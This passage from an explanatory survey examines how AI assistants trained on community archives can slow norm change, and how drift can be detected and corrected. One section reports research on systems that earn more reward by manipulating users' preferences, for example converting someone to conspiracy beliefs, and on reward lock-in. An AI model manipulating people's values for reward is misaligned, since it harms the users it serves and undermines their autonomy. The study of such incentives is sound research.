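The gap between the assistant and the environment is the sum of the two. The table uses the paper's default rates, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, with *v* = 0.002 per step.

| Influence α | Person to environment | Assistant to environment | Person to assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

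The last column stays the same because the assistant is ten steps behind the person, however far the person is behind the environment. Without AI influence, the person is 20 steps behind the environment. At an influence of 0.5, the person is 120 steps behind it and the assistant is 130 steps behind. Anyone who checked only whether the assistant understood its user would find the same small error in every row.

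The model's users have the same difficulty. Their chance of using the assistant depends only on their distance from it, and with the default settings that chance is 99.8% in all three rows. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall behind. The equations leave out part of this trap because α doesn't depend on use, so someone who stopped using the assistant would still be fully influenced by it.

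A model trained once on an archive is a more extreme case because its λ is zero, so the person's gap never settles. At an influence of 0.1, people move at a third of the environment's speed and keep falling further behind.

These results also depend on the environment moving steadily in one direction. If it wandered at random in steps of 0.002, many of the steps would cancel out, and the person's typical gap would be about 0.006 without AI influence and 0.015 at an influence of 0.5. Forum members and their assistants may therefore fall less far behind when the forum's standards swing back and forth than when they change steadily.

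### Recovery from a sudden change

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated shocks, in which the environment jumps to a new position. After a jump of 0.8 units, they counted the steps until people's average utility, a measure of how well their values fit the environment, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the assistant's influence increased, and it slowed sharply when that influence was strong (α above 0.25) and the assistant was slow to update (λ below 0.1).

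The equations explain why. Ignoring random exploration and differences between groups, the speed of recovery depends on the solutions of

$$s^2 + (\alpha + \lambda + w)\,s + \lambda w = 0$$

Both solutions are negative, and the one nearer zero sets the speed of the slowest part of the recovery. With the default rates, that part shrinks to about 37% of its size in 20 steps without AI influence, 46 steps at an AI influence of 0.1, and 128 steps at 0.5.

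In another simulation, the environment jumped by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. People under an influence of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those under 0.5 remained far from the environment. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped and treat the result as a form of value lock-in, in which people stay attached to earlier values after circumstances change.

The paper also proves that every such displacement eventually dies away, so "trapped" is too strong. By the equations, the 0.5 group would still have about 37% of its gap left at step 150, compared with 6% for the 0.1 group. The run ended before the slower group could catch up. Lock-in in the basic model is therefore a long delay, which can still do a lot of harm if the next shock comes before it ends.

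Stronger influence also makes the problem harder to notice. The equations imply that after the 1.5-unit jump, the chance of using the assistant would dip to about 72% at an influence of 0.1 but stay at or above 94% at 0.5. People who are more strongly influenced hardly move away from their assistants, so they see little disagreement that might make them doubt the advice.

### Who decides which way is forward

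The model assumes a best set of values for people to follow and counts any distance from that set as a loss. A critic of a changing norm would deny that such distance is always a loss. When Voat's general forums became more toxic, a model trained on their early archive would have lagged behind the new norm, but members who disliked the change might have welcomed the lag. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical model doesn't distinguish harmful change from useful adaptation, and that attachment to earlier values could protect people from some harmful shifts.

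The modeled assistant also can't help anyone adapt. It learns only from its user, so its estimate always lags behind the user's values, and in a steadily changing environment its influence can only slow the user's adaptation. The conclusion that influence should be as close to zero as possible follows almost directly from this assumption. A real assistant might have access to a forum's new rules before a newcomer learns them. Even simple software can help a group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped people coordinate.

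For an online community, it is also odd to treat the norm as something outside the members, since their shared expectations are the norm. An extension of the model comes closer to this by letting the environment move toward the population's average values at rate κ, while an outside force pushes it at speed *v*. The environment then settles at the speed

$$v_{\text{actual}} = \frac{v}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

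If κ is 0.05 and the other rates are at their defaults, the environment moves at half the outside speed when AI has no influence, a third when AI influence is 0.1, and a seventh when it is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation because assistants slow people down and people then slow the norm down.

Double stagnation would make lag harder to measure. As influence rises from 0 to 0.5, the person's gap to the environment grows only from 0.02 to about 0.034, because the environment also slows. A model could therefore score well on recent judgments partly because it had kept those judgments from changing. A time-split test on the community using the model wouldn't reveal this, so researchers would need to compare that community with similar ones that didn't use the model.

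Real norms may not change as smoothly as the equations describe. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), change often accelerates because each person who adopts a new norm makes it more attractive to the next. If a new norm needs a certain number of early adopters to spread, an assistant that held a few of them back could prevent the change altogether.

The default rates are also chosen rather than measured, and a step doesn't correspond to a day or a month. Fang and colleagues found roughly 0.7 rule changes per subreddit per year, but records like this can't be converted into a value of *v* without measuring how far each change moved the norm.

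### Systems that gain by changing people

The DeepMind assistant has no goal of its own and holds people back only because its estimate is old. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can earn more reward by changing what people want. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that chooses actions one step at a time to collect reward. In the paper's version, the person's reward function can change over time, and the agent's actions can affect how it changes.

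Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. By his current standards, seeing the first one is worth −100 points. But it turns him into a believer, who thinks seeing each further one is worth 100 points. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards, as he judges them at each moment, will therefore convert him, although he didn't want this at the start.

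A system that always uses Bob's initial standards would leave him alone. But if he was already a believer when the system learned his standards, it would try to keep him believing, even if he later lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A model trained once on a forum's archive carries a similar risk.

Retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Once he believed in conspiracy theories, Bob would tell the system he wanted more of them, so the new data would support the old policy. In a forum, members who had grown used to a model's tone might upvote replies that shared it, and the next model would learn it from their votes.

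One partial remedy is to train the system only on immediate reward, so that it gains nothing from changes that would raise its reward later. Training on preference pairs usually comes close to this because it scores one response at a time. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead would account for that loss.

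Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define a system's goal when preferences change. Each could either reward the system for questionable influence or make it too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals requires the system to be at least as good as no system at all by every standard the person might come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement.

These are small invented examples, so they show that an incentive can exist but not how often real systems act on it. They also concern one person's preferences, whereas in a community, changing one member's mind could also change what others expect.

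*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) likewise treats preferences as changing during interaction and as something a system can observe only indirectly. It separates an AI's actions from how the AI presents information and frames options, so researchers can ask which of the two changed someone's preferences.

### Evidence that people pick up a model's habits

All of these models depend on AI influencing people, and the clearest evidence that it does comes from vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts selected for unscripted speech. They estimated how often people would have used the words ChatGPT favors if it had never been released, based on other words whose use had followed similar trends before the release. In science and technology podcasts,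 use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

But by the end of the data, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the estimate, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected. The decline began around the time a newer model became free and more people recognized "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If some speakers avoided the word for that reason, they were moving away from the model's habits, which the DeepMind equations don't allow.

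Another problem is that ChatGPT may have favored words that were already spreading. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, suggests that models may amplify existing changes and concludes that it can't definitively attribute the changes to AI. The podcast study's estimate based on other words partly addresses this problem. Either way, picking up a word is different from adopting a view about what others should say.

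### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the feedback loop between people and models eventually leads a population to settle on false beliefs. In its mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person tells the AI their current belief, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence even though it includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

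If *a* is how much the AI trusts each person and *b* is how much each person trusts the AI, the group converges on a false answer when

$$(N-1)\,a\,b > 1$$

With 100 people, the condition is met when both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. That looks easy in a large population, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. The result also assumes that there is a true answer, and a norm about sarcasm may not have one. Only the loss of variety and the growth of unjustified confidence carry over to such a norm.

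The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions taken from four r/ChangeMyView discussions and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's opinions. On each topic, the group's opinions moved close to one end of the range.

This may reflect GPT-4.1-Nano more than people, because the model played both the agents and the authority. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their opinions on a topic before and after reading comments about it. A language model played each person using a profile that included their initial opinion, but it did not reproduce their changes of opinion well.

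The test on real data used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and kept the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They measured how varied those concepts were and checked whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a new version of the model.

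On their main measure, it did so at all three switches. But over the whole period, variety fell among conversations with GPT-4 and rose among those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, the switches had a negative effect on all six measures of variety, but only two effects were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. There were only three switches, and something else could have changed at about the same time. The hypothesis also requires each new version to have learned from people influenced by earlier versions, and the conversations can't show whether that happened. Most importantly, the test measured the range of subjects people wrote about, so the drops indicate topic drift rather than norm drift.

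### When models write part of the archive

A model can also affect its successors without changing anyone's mind, by writing posts that end up in their training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of web pages that crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. These figures cover the web as a whole, so they don't show how much of any forum's archive is machine-written.

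In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 9 million longer Reddit comments posted in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if their detector classified it as such with very high confidence. Such comments were rare overall but reached 6.3% on r/askscience in July 2023 and 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023. In discussion subreddits, including r/changemyview and r/politics, the highest monthly share was 1.3%.

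La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine-written and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. The scores differed clearly in only 26, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. A model trained on votes would therefore usually learn from machine-written comments as accepted contributions. These comments also had a recognizable style, with more praise and fewer references to shared experience than human comments, so training on them could make a model sound more like an assistant and less like a community member.

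The detector's errors make both findings less certain. It flagged comments posted on r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed, many of them repetitive and unpunctuated, and seven of the clear differences in scores came from that subreddit. It probably also missed many machine-written comments, since a slightly less strict threshold doubled the estimate. The comparison of scores also didn't account for a comment's topic or its author's popularity.

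Later evidence doesn't show a surge in machine-written answers either. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that machine-written text did not rise faster in communities where people seek information than in the others. This comparison would miss an increase that affected both groups equally.

Even a modest share of model-written replies could delay a model's adjustment to a new norm. Suppose everyone on a forum stops being sarcastic, but a model trained on the old archive writes 25 of every 100 new replies, all sarcastic. In a new archive, a quarter of the community's replies would then appear to be sarcastic, although no member wrote that way. Density-guided training might be especially vulnerable because replies from one model tend to resemble one another and could form a dense cluster.

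Whether the distortion keeps growing depends partly on how much people continue to write. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, considered a series of models that each learn from a growing archive. Between one model and the next, people add *m* new examples and the latest model adds *k*. If each model's output differs from its training data by at most δ on some measure of bias, the total distortion never exceeds

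$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is 1.33δ if people write 75 of every 100 new examples, and 10δ if they write only 10. δ depends on how the model chooses its output. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data has a small δ, while one that always gives the most common answer can have a large one. In the earlier example of density-guided training, an archive with 90% sarcastic replies led to a model that preferred sarcasm nearly every time, which would make δ about 0.1.

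This limit is reassuring only for a community whose norms stay the same. Taori and Hashimoto assume that people's new examples always follow the original pattern and that the models don't affect what people write. If members' standards change, a model that stays close to the original pattern has stale alignment.

Models that learn from one another could be another source of distortion. In a further extension of the DeepMind model, assistants that learn from each other faster than from their users become more alike, and each stays some distance from its own user. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of training data among different numbers of models and retrained them on their own output ten times. A single model deteriorated faster than a varied group, and the best number of models increased with each round. The experiment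 measured general performance, so whether using several models would also preserve differences between communities' norms is still untested.

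## Detecting that a norm has shifted

Anyone who runs a model in a community needs a way to notice when it has become outdated. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between monitoring the data that reach a model and monitoring the model's errors. In a forum, the first approach tracks what people post, and the second compares the model's predictions with moderators' decisions. Monitoring posts is much easier because nobody has to judge them, but it can miss norm drift, which is a change in how posts are judged.

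### Comparing posts from two periods

A widely used method for comparing two sets of texts comes from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. Like density-guided optimization, it can use embeddings and a kernel *k*, which is near 1 for similar texts and near 0 for very different ones. With *m* posts from an earlier period (*x*) and *n* from a later one (*y*), it estimates a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

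$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,\,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity between posts within each period. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between posts from different periods. If nothing has changed, posts are as similar across periods as within them, and the result is close to 0. The test signals a change when the result exceeds a threshold that it would rarely exceed by chance.

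Gretton and colleagues proved that, with a suitable kernel, the true MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The test can therefore detect any kind of change, including topic drift. In the debate forum example, taxes fell from 80% of comments to 20% and dating made up the rest, while members judged each topic as before. If the kernel is 1 for two comments on the same topic and 0 otherwise, two comments from the same period share a topic 68% of the time, and two from different periods 32%. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72, which is a very large change even though no norm has shifted.

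The test can also miss a real change in norms. If people keep posting the same things but members start rejecting half of them, the distribution of posts stays the same and MMD² is 0. Running the test on accepted posts alone would catch this, though it would still react to new topics. Running it once on all posts and once on accepted posts would be more informative. If only the accepted posts had changed, the likely cause would be a change in members' judgments. But this comparison requires the text of removed posts, which most archives lack.

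Gretton and colleagues also describe a way to see what changed. For any post, software can calculate its average similarity to the earlier posts minus its average similarity to the later ones. A moderator could often tell whether an alarm came from a news event or from a new way of talking by reading the posts with the highest and lowest values.

### Monitoring without constant false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Running an independent test every week for a year would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Methods for continuous monitoring instead control the average time before the first false alarm.

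Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a series of bets. Before each new post arrives, software guesses how posts have changed, for example by becoming more sarcastic. It scores the new post for sarcasm and subtracts the average score of a calibration set, which is a sample of posts from before monitoring began. The difference is the return *r_t*, and the evidence for a change is

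$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t)$$

where *M*₀ is 0 and λ_t is the size of the bet. Suppose a sarcastic post scores 1, any other post scores 0, and 20% of the calibration posts are sarcastic. With λ at 0.5, a sarcastic post multiplies the evidence by 1.4 and any other post multiplies it by 0.9. As long as 20% of new posts are sarcastic, these factors average exactly 1, and the evidence grows on average only by the 1 added at each step. If half of new posts are sarcastic, the average factor is 1.15 and the evidence soon grows very quickly. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the first false alarm should take at least 1,000 posts on average. This guarantee strictly holds only for very large calibration sets, but in the experiments 30 examples were enough.

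The software can revise its guess after every post, so nobody has to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. In one version, a language model writes the guesses in words, so moderators get a description of the change along with the alarm. Across three real datasets, monitors that revised their guesses detected changes faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm rate. The change Zhou and colleagues inserted into text was a change of topic, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a change in norms.

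Detectors that look for shifts in conversations can give many false alarms. In *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025), the best detector flagged 93% of 316 dialogues that contained a drift, but also 35% of the 84 that didn't. If a forum's norms changed in 5 months out of 100, a monthly detector with these rates would raise about 38 alarms, of which only about 5 would be real. The paper's best detector compared messages with a reference set of normal ones, while a version that compared them with a window within the same dialogue raised false alarms in 99% of the dialogues without a drift.

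### Tracking a model's disagreements with moderators

A community can monitor judgments by keeping a model fixed and checking its predictions against new moderator decisions. *Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, introduced a standard way to do this, the Drift Detection Method (DDM).

1. After each decision *i*, DDM updates *p_i*, the share of decisions so far that the model predicted wrongly, and its standard deviation, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$.
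2. It stores the values from the point where *p_i* + *s_i* was lowest, as *p*_min and *s*_min.
3. It gives a warning when *p_i* + *s_i* reaches *p*_min + 2*s*_min.
4. It declares a drift when *p_i* + *s_i* reaches *p*_min + 3*s*_min, and dates the new period from the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has been wrong on about 20% of 1,000 decisions. The standard deviation is then about 0.013, so the warning level is 0.225 and the drift level is 0.238. If the moderators' standards change and the model's error rate rises to 30%, DDM gives a warning after about 150 more decisions and declares a drift after about 360. After 10,000 stable decisions, the same change would take about 880 decisions to detect, because DDM averages the new errors over a longer record.

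*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which avoids this dilution by keeping a window of recent results. It splits the window in two and signals a drift when the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. The window's length depends on how much the data have been changing, so the user doesn't have to choose it.

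Both methods detect changes in a model's error rate, which can rise without any norm drift. At the German newspaper, DDM would probably have raised an alarm in March 2020, when comments filled with a word that the older classifier had never learned. Having moderators judge a fixed set of old comments again would help distinguish norm drift from a change in the comments themselves. DDM also responds only to rising errors. If a model had always been too strict about sarcasm and the moderators then became equally strict, its error rate would fall and DDM would not raise an alarm.

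Moderators' decisions are also hard to obtain. Gama and colleagues assume that the correct answer arrives after each prediction, but on Reddit, a moderator might not yet have seen a comment that is still up. Since about 93% of the removals that Ye and colleagues found happened within a week, a monitor could wait a week before counting a comment as accepted. It would still count some comments that nobody reviewed as accepted.

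A monitor that tracks a model's errors can also miss a change if the model keeps learning. Minato and colleagues tested this with an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that update themselves as new answers arrive. A monitor added up the forest's excess errors and raised an alarm when the total reached a threshold. At a threshold of 25, the monitor missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. The forest adapted faster to the larger changes, so its excess errors stopped before the total reached 25.

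The data were artificial and came with immediate answers, and most community-trained language models don't update after every comment. Minato and colleagues expect DDM to have the same weakness, though their experiments confirmed it only for two related detectors. A community could avoid this weakness by monitoring a frozen copy of the model.

The same approach works for preferences. Keswani and colleagues used it to check whether models' errors on kidney choices grew after training, though only for individuals and over about a week.

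### How many comments a test needs

Detecting a small change in the rate at which moderators reject comments takes a lot of data. Suppose the rate rises from 6.5%, close to the German newspaper's, to 8%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of comments needed from each period is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

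where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and 80%. This gives 7.84 × 0.134 / 0.000225, or about 4,700 comments.

The newspaper received that many comments in about 11 days. Voat's /v/gifs, which had 78,381 posts and comments in its entire history, would have needed about five months on average. By the time enough data had accumulated after a change, the norm might have changed again.

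The formula also assumes that moderators judged each comment separately. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that almost 40% of the comments in its moderation logs were there because moderators had put an entire thread under review. A hundred comments from one such thread may represent only one decision, so the requirement could be well above 4,700.

A shift in how moderators treat one kind of comment takes far less data to detect in those comments than in the overall rejection rate. Suppose sarcastic replies make up 5% of comments, and moderators start removing 40% of them instead of 10%. This change would raise the overall rejection rate only from 6.5% to 8%. A researcher who looked only at sarcastic replies would need about 30 from each period, or about 600 comments of all kinds per period. But the researcher has to know in advance to look at sarcasm. Someone who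 tested 20 kinds of comment at the 5% level would expect one false alarm even if nothing had changed. Zhou and colleagues try to avoid both problems with adaptive bets.

### Looking for breaks in Voat's history

When a record is already complete, researchers can look back and estimate when it changed. Tomašević and colleagues did this with Voat, where general-interest forums became more toxic in the years when users arrived from banned Reddit communities. They fitted each monthly series with a line that could change once, and chose the month τ that left the smallest total squared error:

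$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_{t} \big(y_t - \hat{y}_t(\tau)\big)^2$$

Here *y_t* is the measured value in month *t*, and ŷ_t(τ) is the fitted value if the break comes at τ. Each side of the break had to have at least six months of data. The measure of a break's strength is the squared error of the line with the break divided by that of a single straight line. A ratio of 0.36 means that allowing a break removed 64% of the error. A line with a break can always fit at least as well as a straight one, so a ratio below 1 is not by itself evidence of a change.

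They used a residual bootstrap to see how stable each break date was. They took the gaps between the data and the fitted line, reassigned them at random to create a new series, and estimated the break again. They did this 200 times and reported the range containing the middle 90% of the dates.

The table covers seven series for each measure, one for each of six forums and one for the forums combined.

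| Measure | Breaks within three months of the September 2018 ban | Median error ratio | Dates of the breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing of newcomers and existing users | 5 of 7 | 0.36 | February 2017 to January 2019 |
| Inequality in links among existing users | None | 0.18 | All in July 2015 |
| Average toxicity | None | 0.60 | February 2015 to March 2020 |

The first two measures match the bans well, since the July 2015 breaks came a month after the first ban. But some of the match, though probably not all, may come from reclassifying newcomers as existing users at each ban.

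Toxicity is closer to a norm than the other two measures, but its breaks don't match the timing of the bans well. Six of the seven came before the nearest ban, and the other, on /v/technology, came five months after one. Tomašević and colleagues interpret this as a gradual rise followed by a plateau. Their method has to place a break somewhere, even on a smooth curve.

They also warn that the bootstrap ignores autocorrelation, the tendency of neighboring months to resemble each other. Many of the same people post from one month to the next, so a high month is likely to follow another high month. Shuffling the gaps breaks up these runs and can make a date look more certain than it is. For mixing on /v/gaming, for example, the whole range was a single month, October 2018. The researchers recommend reading the ranges as descriptive checks, not as formal confidence intervals.

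Peel and Clauset (2014), in *Detecting change points in the large-scale structure of evolving networks*, used a stricter check. They simulated 1,000 sequences from a model in which nothing changed, found the strongest apparent break in each, and counted how often it was as strong as the one in the real data. Their method also distinguishes an unusual week from a lasting shift. They studied who interacts with whom, but the same check could work for toxicity if each simulated month resembled the months before and after it as much as real months do.

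### Disagreement among moderators

If some moderators adopt a new standard earlier than others, moderators may start to disagree with each other before the overall removal rate changes much. Park and colleagues provide some support for this idea, since they found that strong norms with little agreement behind them changed the most.

Alipour and colleagues studied disagreement in 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits, covering the five years up to the release of ChatGPT. They called a case disputed if one moderator had approved and another had removed the same content, and found that about one in seven cases were disputed.

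However, in 87% of the disputed cases, a bot made the first decision and a human made the last, usually restoring what the bot had removed. In one, a racism filter removed a harmless comment because the writer called themselves a "europoor". Such cases are evidence of a crude filter, not of a change in members' expectations. If a moderator added a poorly chosen keyword to the filter, the dispute rate could jump suddenly.

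Disputes that began and ended with humans are more relevant, but they made up only 8% of disputed cases, or roughly 1% of all cases. (The paper also reports that 54% of the actions in disputed cases came from cases without bots, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% figure.) By the formula above, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 cases from each period. When one human reversed another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Some of these disputes may therefore be experienced moderators correcting new ones, and their number could rise whenever a subreddit recruits moderators.

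Disputes also complicate error monitoring. The best language model in the study had an F1 score, averaged over approvals and removals, of about 0.61 on cases that humans had decided without dispute and 0.51 on cases they disputed. A model could therefore make more errors simply because moderators were receiving more borderline comments.

Alipour and colleagues did not test whether disagreement rises before a norm changes. Researchers could check this by comparing monthly dispute rates with the dates of rule changes, taken from archived rule pages.

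### Criteria learned from removals

A second possible signal is the set of phrases that make removal more likely. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained a separate model for each of 97 subreddits. Each model learned to score a random phrase from a comment and the rest of the text separately, so that the two scores together predicted whether moderators had removed the comment. After training, the model could score a phrase by itself.

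The word "Russian" scored 0.96 out of 1 on r/politics, where people used it to accuse one another of being spies, but averaged 0.56 across subreddits. On r/fantasyfootball, high scores for phrases such as "should I use" seemed to reflect a ban on threads about a person's own team. The models averaged an F1 score of 0.69 when they used only three-word phrases, compared with 0.81 for a model that read whole comments. Short phrases therefore capture much of what moderators removed, but not all of it.

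Researchers could train one such model on each period and compare the scores. If the score for "idiot" fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the subreddit might have become more tolerant of insults. This would be easier to interpret than a change in the overall removal rate, because both models score the same word. Researchers would also need to train two models on random halves of one period to see how much scores differ by chance.

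Kim and colleagues compared subreddits with one another and left changes over time to future work, so nobody has yet shown that these scores can signal a change in norms.

Such a comparison could also mislead because a phrase's score depends on how people use it. "Russian" might score lower in a later year just because people had stopped using it as an accusation. The models can also react to a word regardless of its context. When the researchers had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 neutral comments containing the word "mod", 16 of 60 models predicted that moderators would remove every one.

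The dates of the training data are another concern, as they were in Spangher and colleagues' study. The removed comments spanned May 2016 to March 2017, but the comments added for comparison came only from October and November 2016. A name that was in the news in February 2017 might therefore score high even if moderators had no objection to it.

### Who changed the norm

Suppose a detector correctly shows that moderators now remove 40% of sarcastic replies instead of 10%. Members may have grown tired of sarcasm and asked for stricter enforcement, an organized group may have flooded the moderators with reports, or a new moderator may dislike sarcasm. Any of these could produce the same removal rate, the same rise in a model's errors and the same break in a chart.

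Moderation logs can narrow down the possible causes. If every long-serving moderator became stricter in the same month, a single new recruit is unlikely to be the cause. Campaigns are harder to identify because their participants can look like ordinary members. Alipour and colleagues found that brigading, in which people from one subreddit manipulate discussions in another, made up about 8% of the disputed cases they could classify by reason, a larger share than among undisputed cases.

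Even a complete log might not show whether the community itself decided on the change. Members may have chosen the new moderator because they wanted stricter rules. People who arrived as part of a campaign may have stayed and become most of the membership. A recorded vote, like those in the subreddit for trading goods by mail, is more direct evidence, though only of what the voters wanted.

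## Ways to keep a model current and what they cost

When a forum's members have clearly turned against sarcasm, its model needs updating. The operators could retrain the model on a larger archive, as Fono and colleagues did every 13 weeks with their Stack Exchange classifier, but the old judgments would still be in the data and might outnumber the new ones for years.

### Giving recent judgments more weight

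Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, changed DPO so that older preference pairs count for less. Their method, non-stationary DPO, minimizes this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1}\,\log \sigma(m_i)$$

Here *m_i* is the margin for pair *i*, calculated as in ordinary DPO, *t_i* is the period when people made the judgment, and *T* is the present. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If the periods are months and γ is 0.9, a pair from last month has a weight of 1 and a pair from a year earlier has a weight of 0.28. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ordinary DPO.

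Son and colleagues proved a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best model for present preferences. The proof covers a simplified model, not a full language model. It allows preferences to change suddenly or gradually, but it assumes that the total change stays within a known amount and that every period has enough data. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. When preferences never change, standard methods need only four times as many.

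The limit also grows with the square root of the total change, so more data helps only if that change grows more slowly than the square root of the number of pairs. A forum whose norms change at a steady pace doesn't meet this condition.

The researchers constructed all the drift in their experiments. In the simplest one, preferences generated by a formula stayed fixed for 33 periods, changed gradually over the next 33, and stayed fixed for the last 34. Ordinary DPO was the least accurate on the final preferences. Non-stationary DPO was about as accurate as a sliding window, which trains only on recent pairs, but needed fewer training steps. Discount factors from 0.5 to 0.9 all gave similar final accuracy. This was an easy test for discounting, because even at 0.9, about 97% of the weight fell on pairs from after the change ended.

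The other experiments used Llama 2, an older language model, and didn't include a sliding window. To test gradual change, the researchers shifted American survey answers on global issues toward answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 periods. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the period in the prompt hardly helped, so adding the year to a model's prompts may do little to keep it current.

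To test sudden change, the researchers labeled pairs with one automatic reward model before a certain period and another from then on. When the switch came at period 81 of 100, only a fifth of the pairs reflected the new preferences, but a discount factor of 0.95 gave those pairs about 65% of the weight. Non-stationary DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 points when the switch was late and reversed most of the labels. The two methods did about equally well when the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, and when nothing changed.

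In another test, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. The researchers used the date of the switch to calculate the discount factor, so that every pair from before it had less than about 1% of the weight of the newest pairs. A forum rarely knows the date of such a switch, so it would have to choose a factor with much less information.

That choice is a trade-off between speed and data. In the earlier example of density-guided training, the archive held 900 sarcastic replies and 100 plain ones. Suppose the sarcastic replies are all 12 months older. The plain ones have more total weight only if

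$$9\,\gamma^{12} < 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma < 9^{-1/12} \approx 0.83$$

If a forum collects the same number of judgments every month, the total weight of a long archive is 1/(1 − γ) months of data. When γ is 0.83, that is about six months, even if the archive covers ten years. The older judgments still help a little, so the results are about as noisy as those from 11 months of equally weighted data, which is roughly three times the noise of weighting all ten years equally.

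A factor of 0.83 also only gives the two styles equal weight. If the 900 and 100 were votes in preference pairs, ordinary training would then give the model no preference between sarcastic and plain replies. A nine-to-one preference for plain replies would require a factor of 0.69, which leaves the weight of about three months of replies. Density-guided training would change more abruptly. If each past reply's contribution to the density score were discounted the same way, a factor just below 0.83 would switch the winner in nearly every pair from sarcastic to plain.

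The table shows the trade-off for a long archive with equal numbers of judgments each month and a norm that reverses all at once.

| Monthly discount factor | Total weight in months of data | Months until the new norm outweighs the old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
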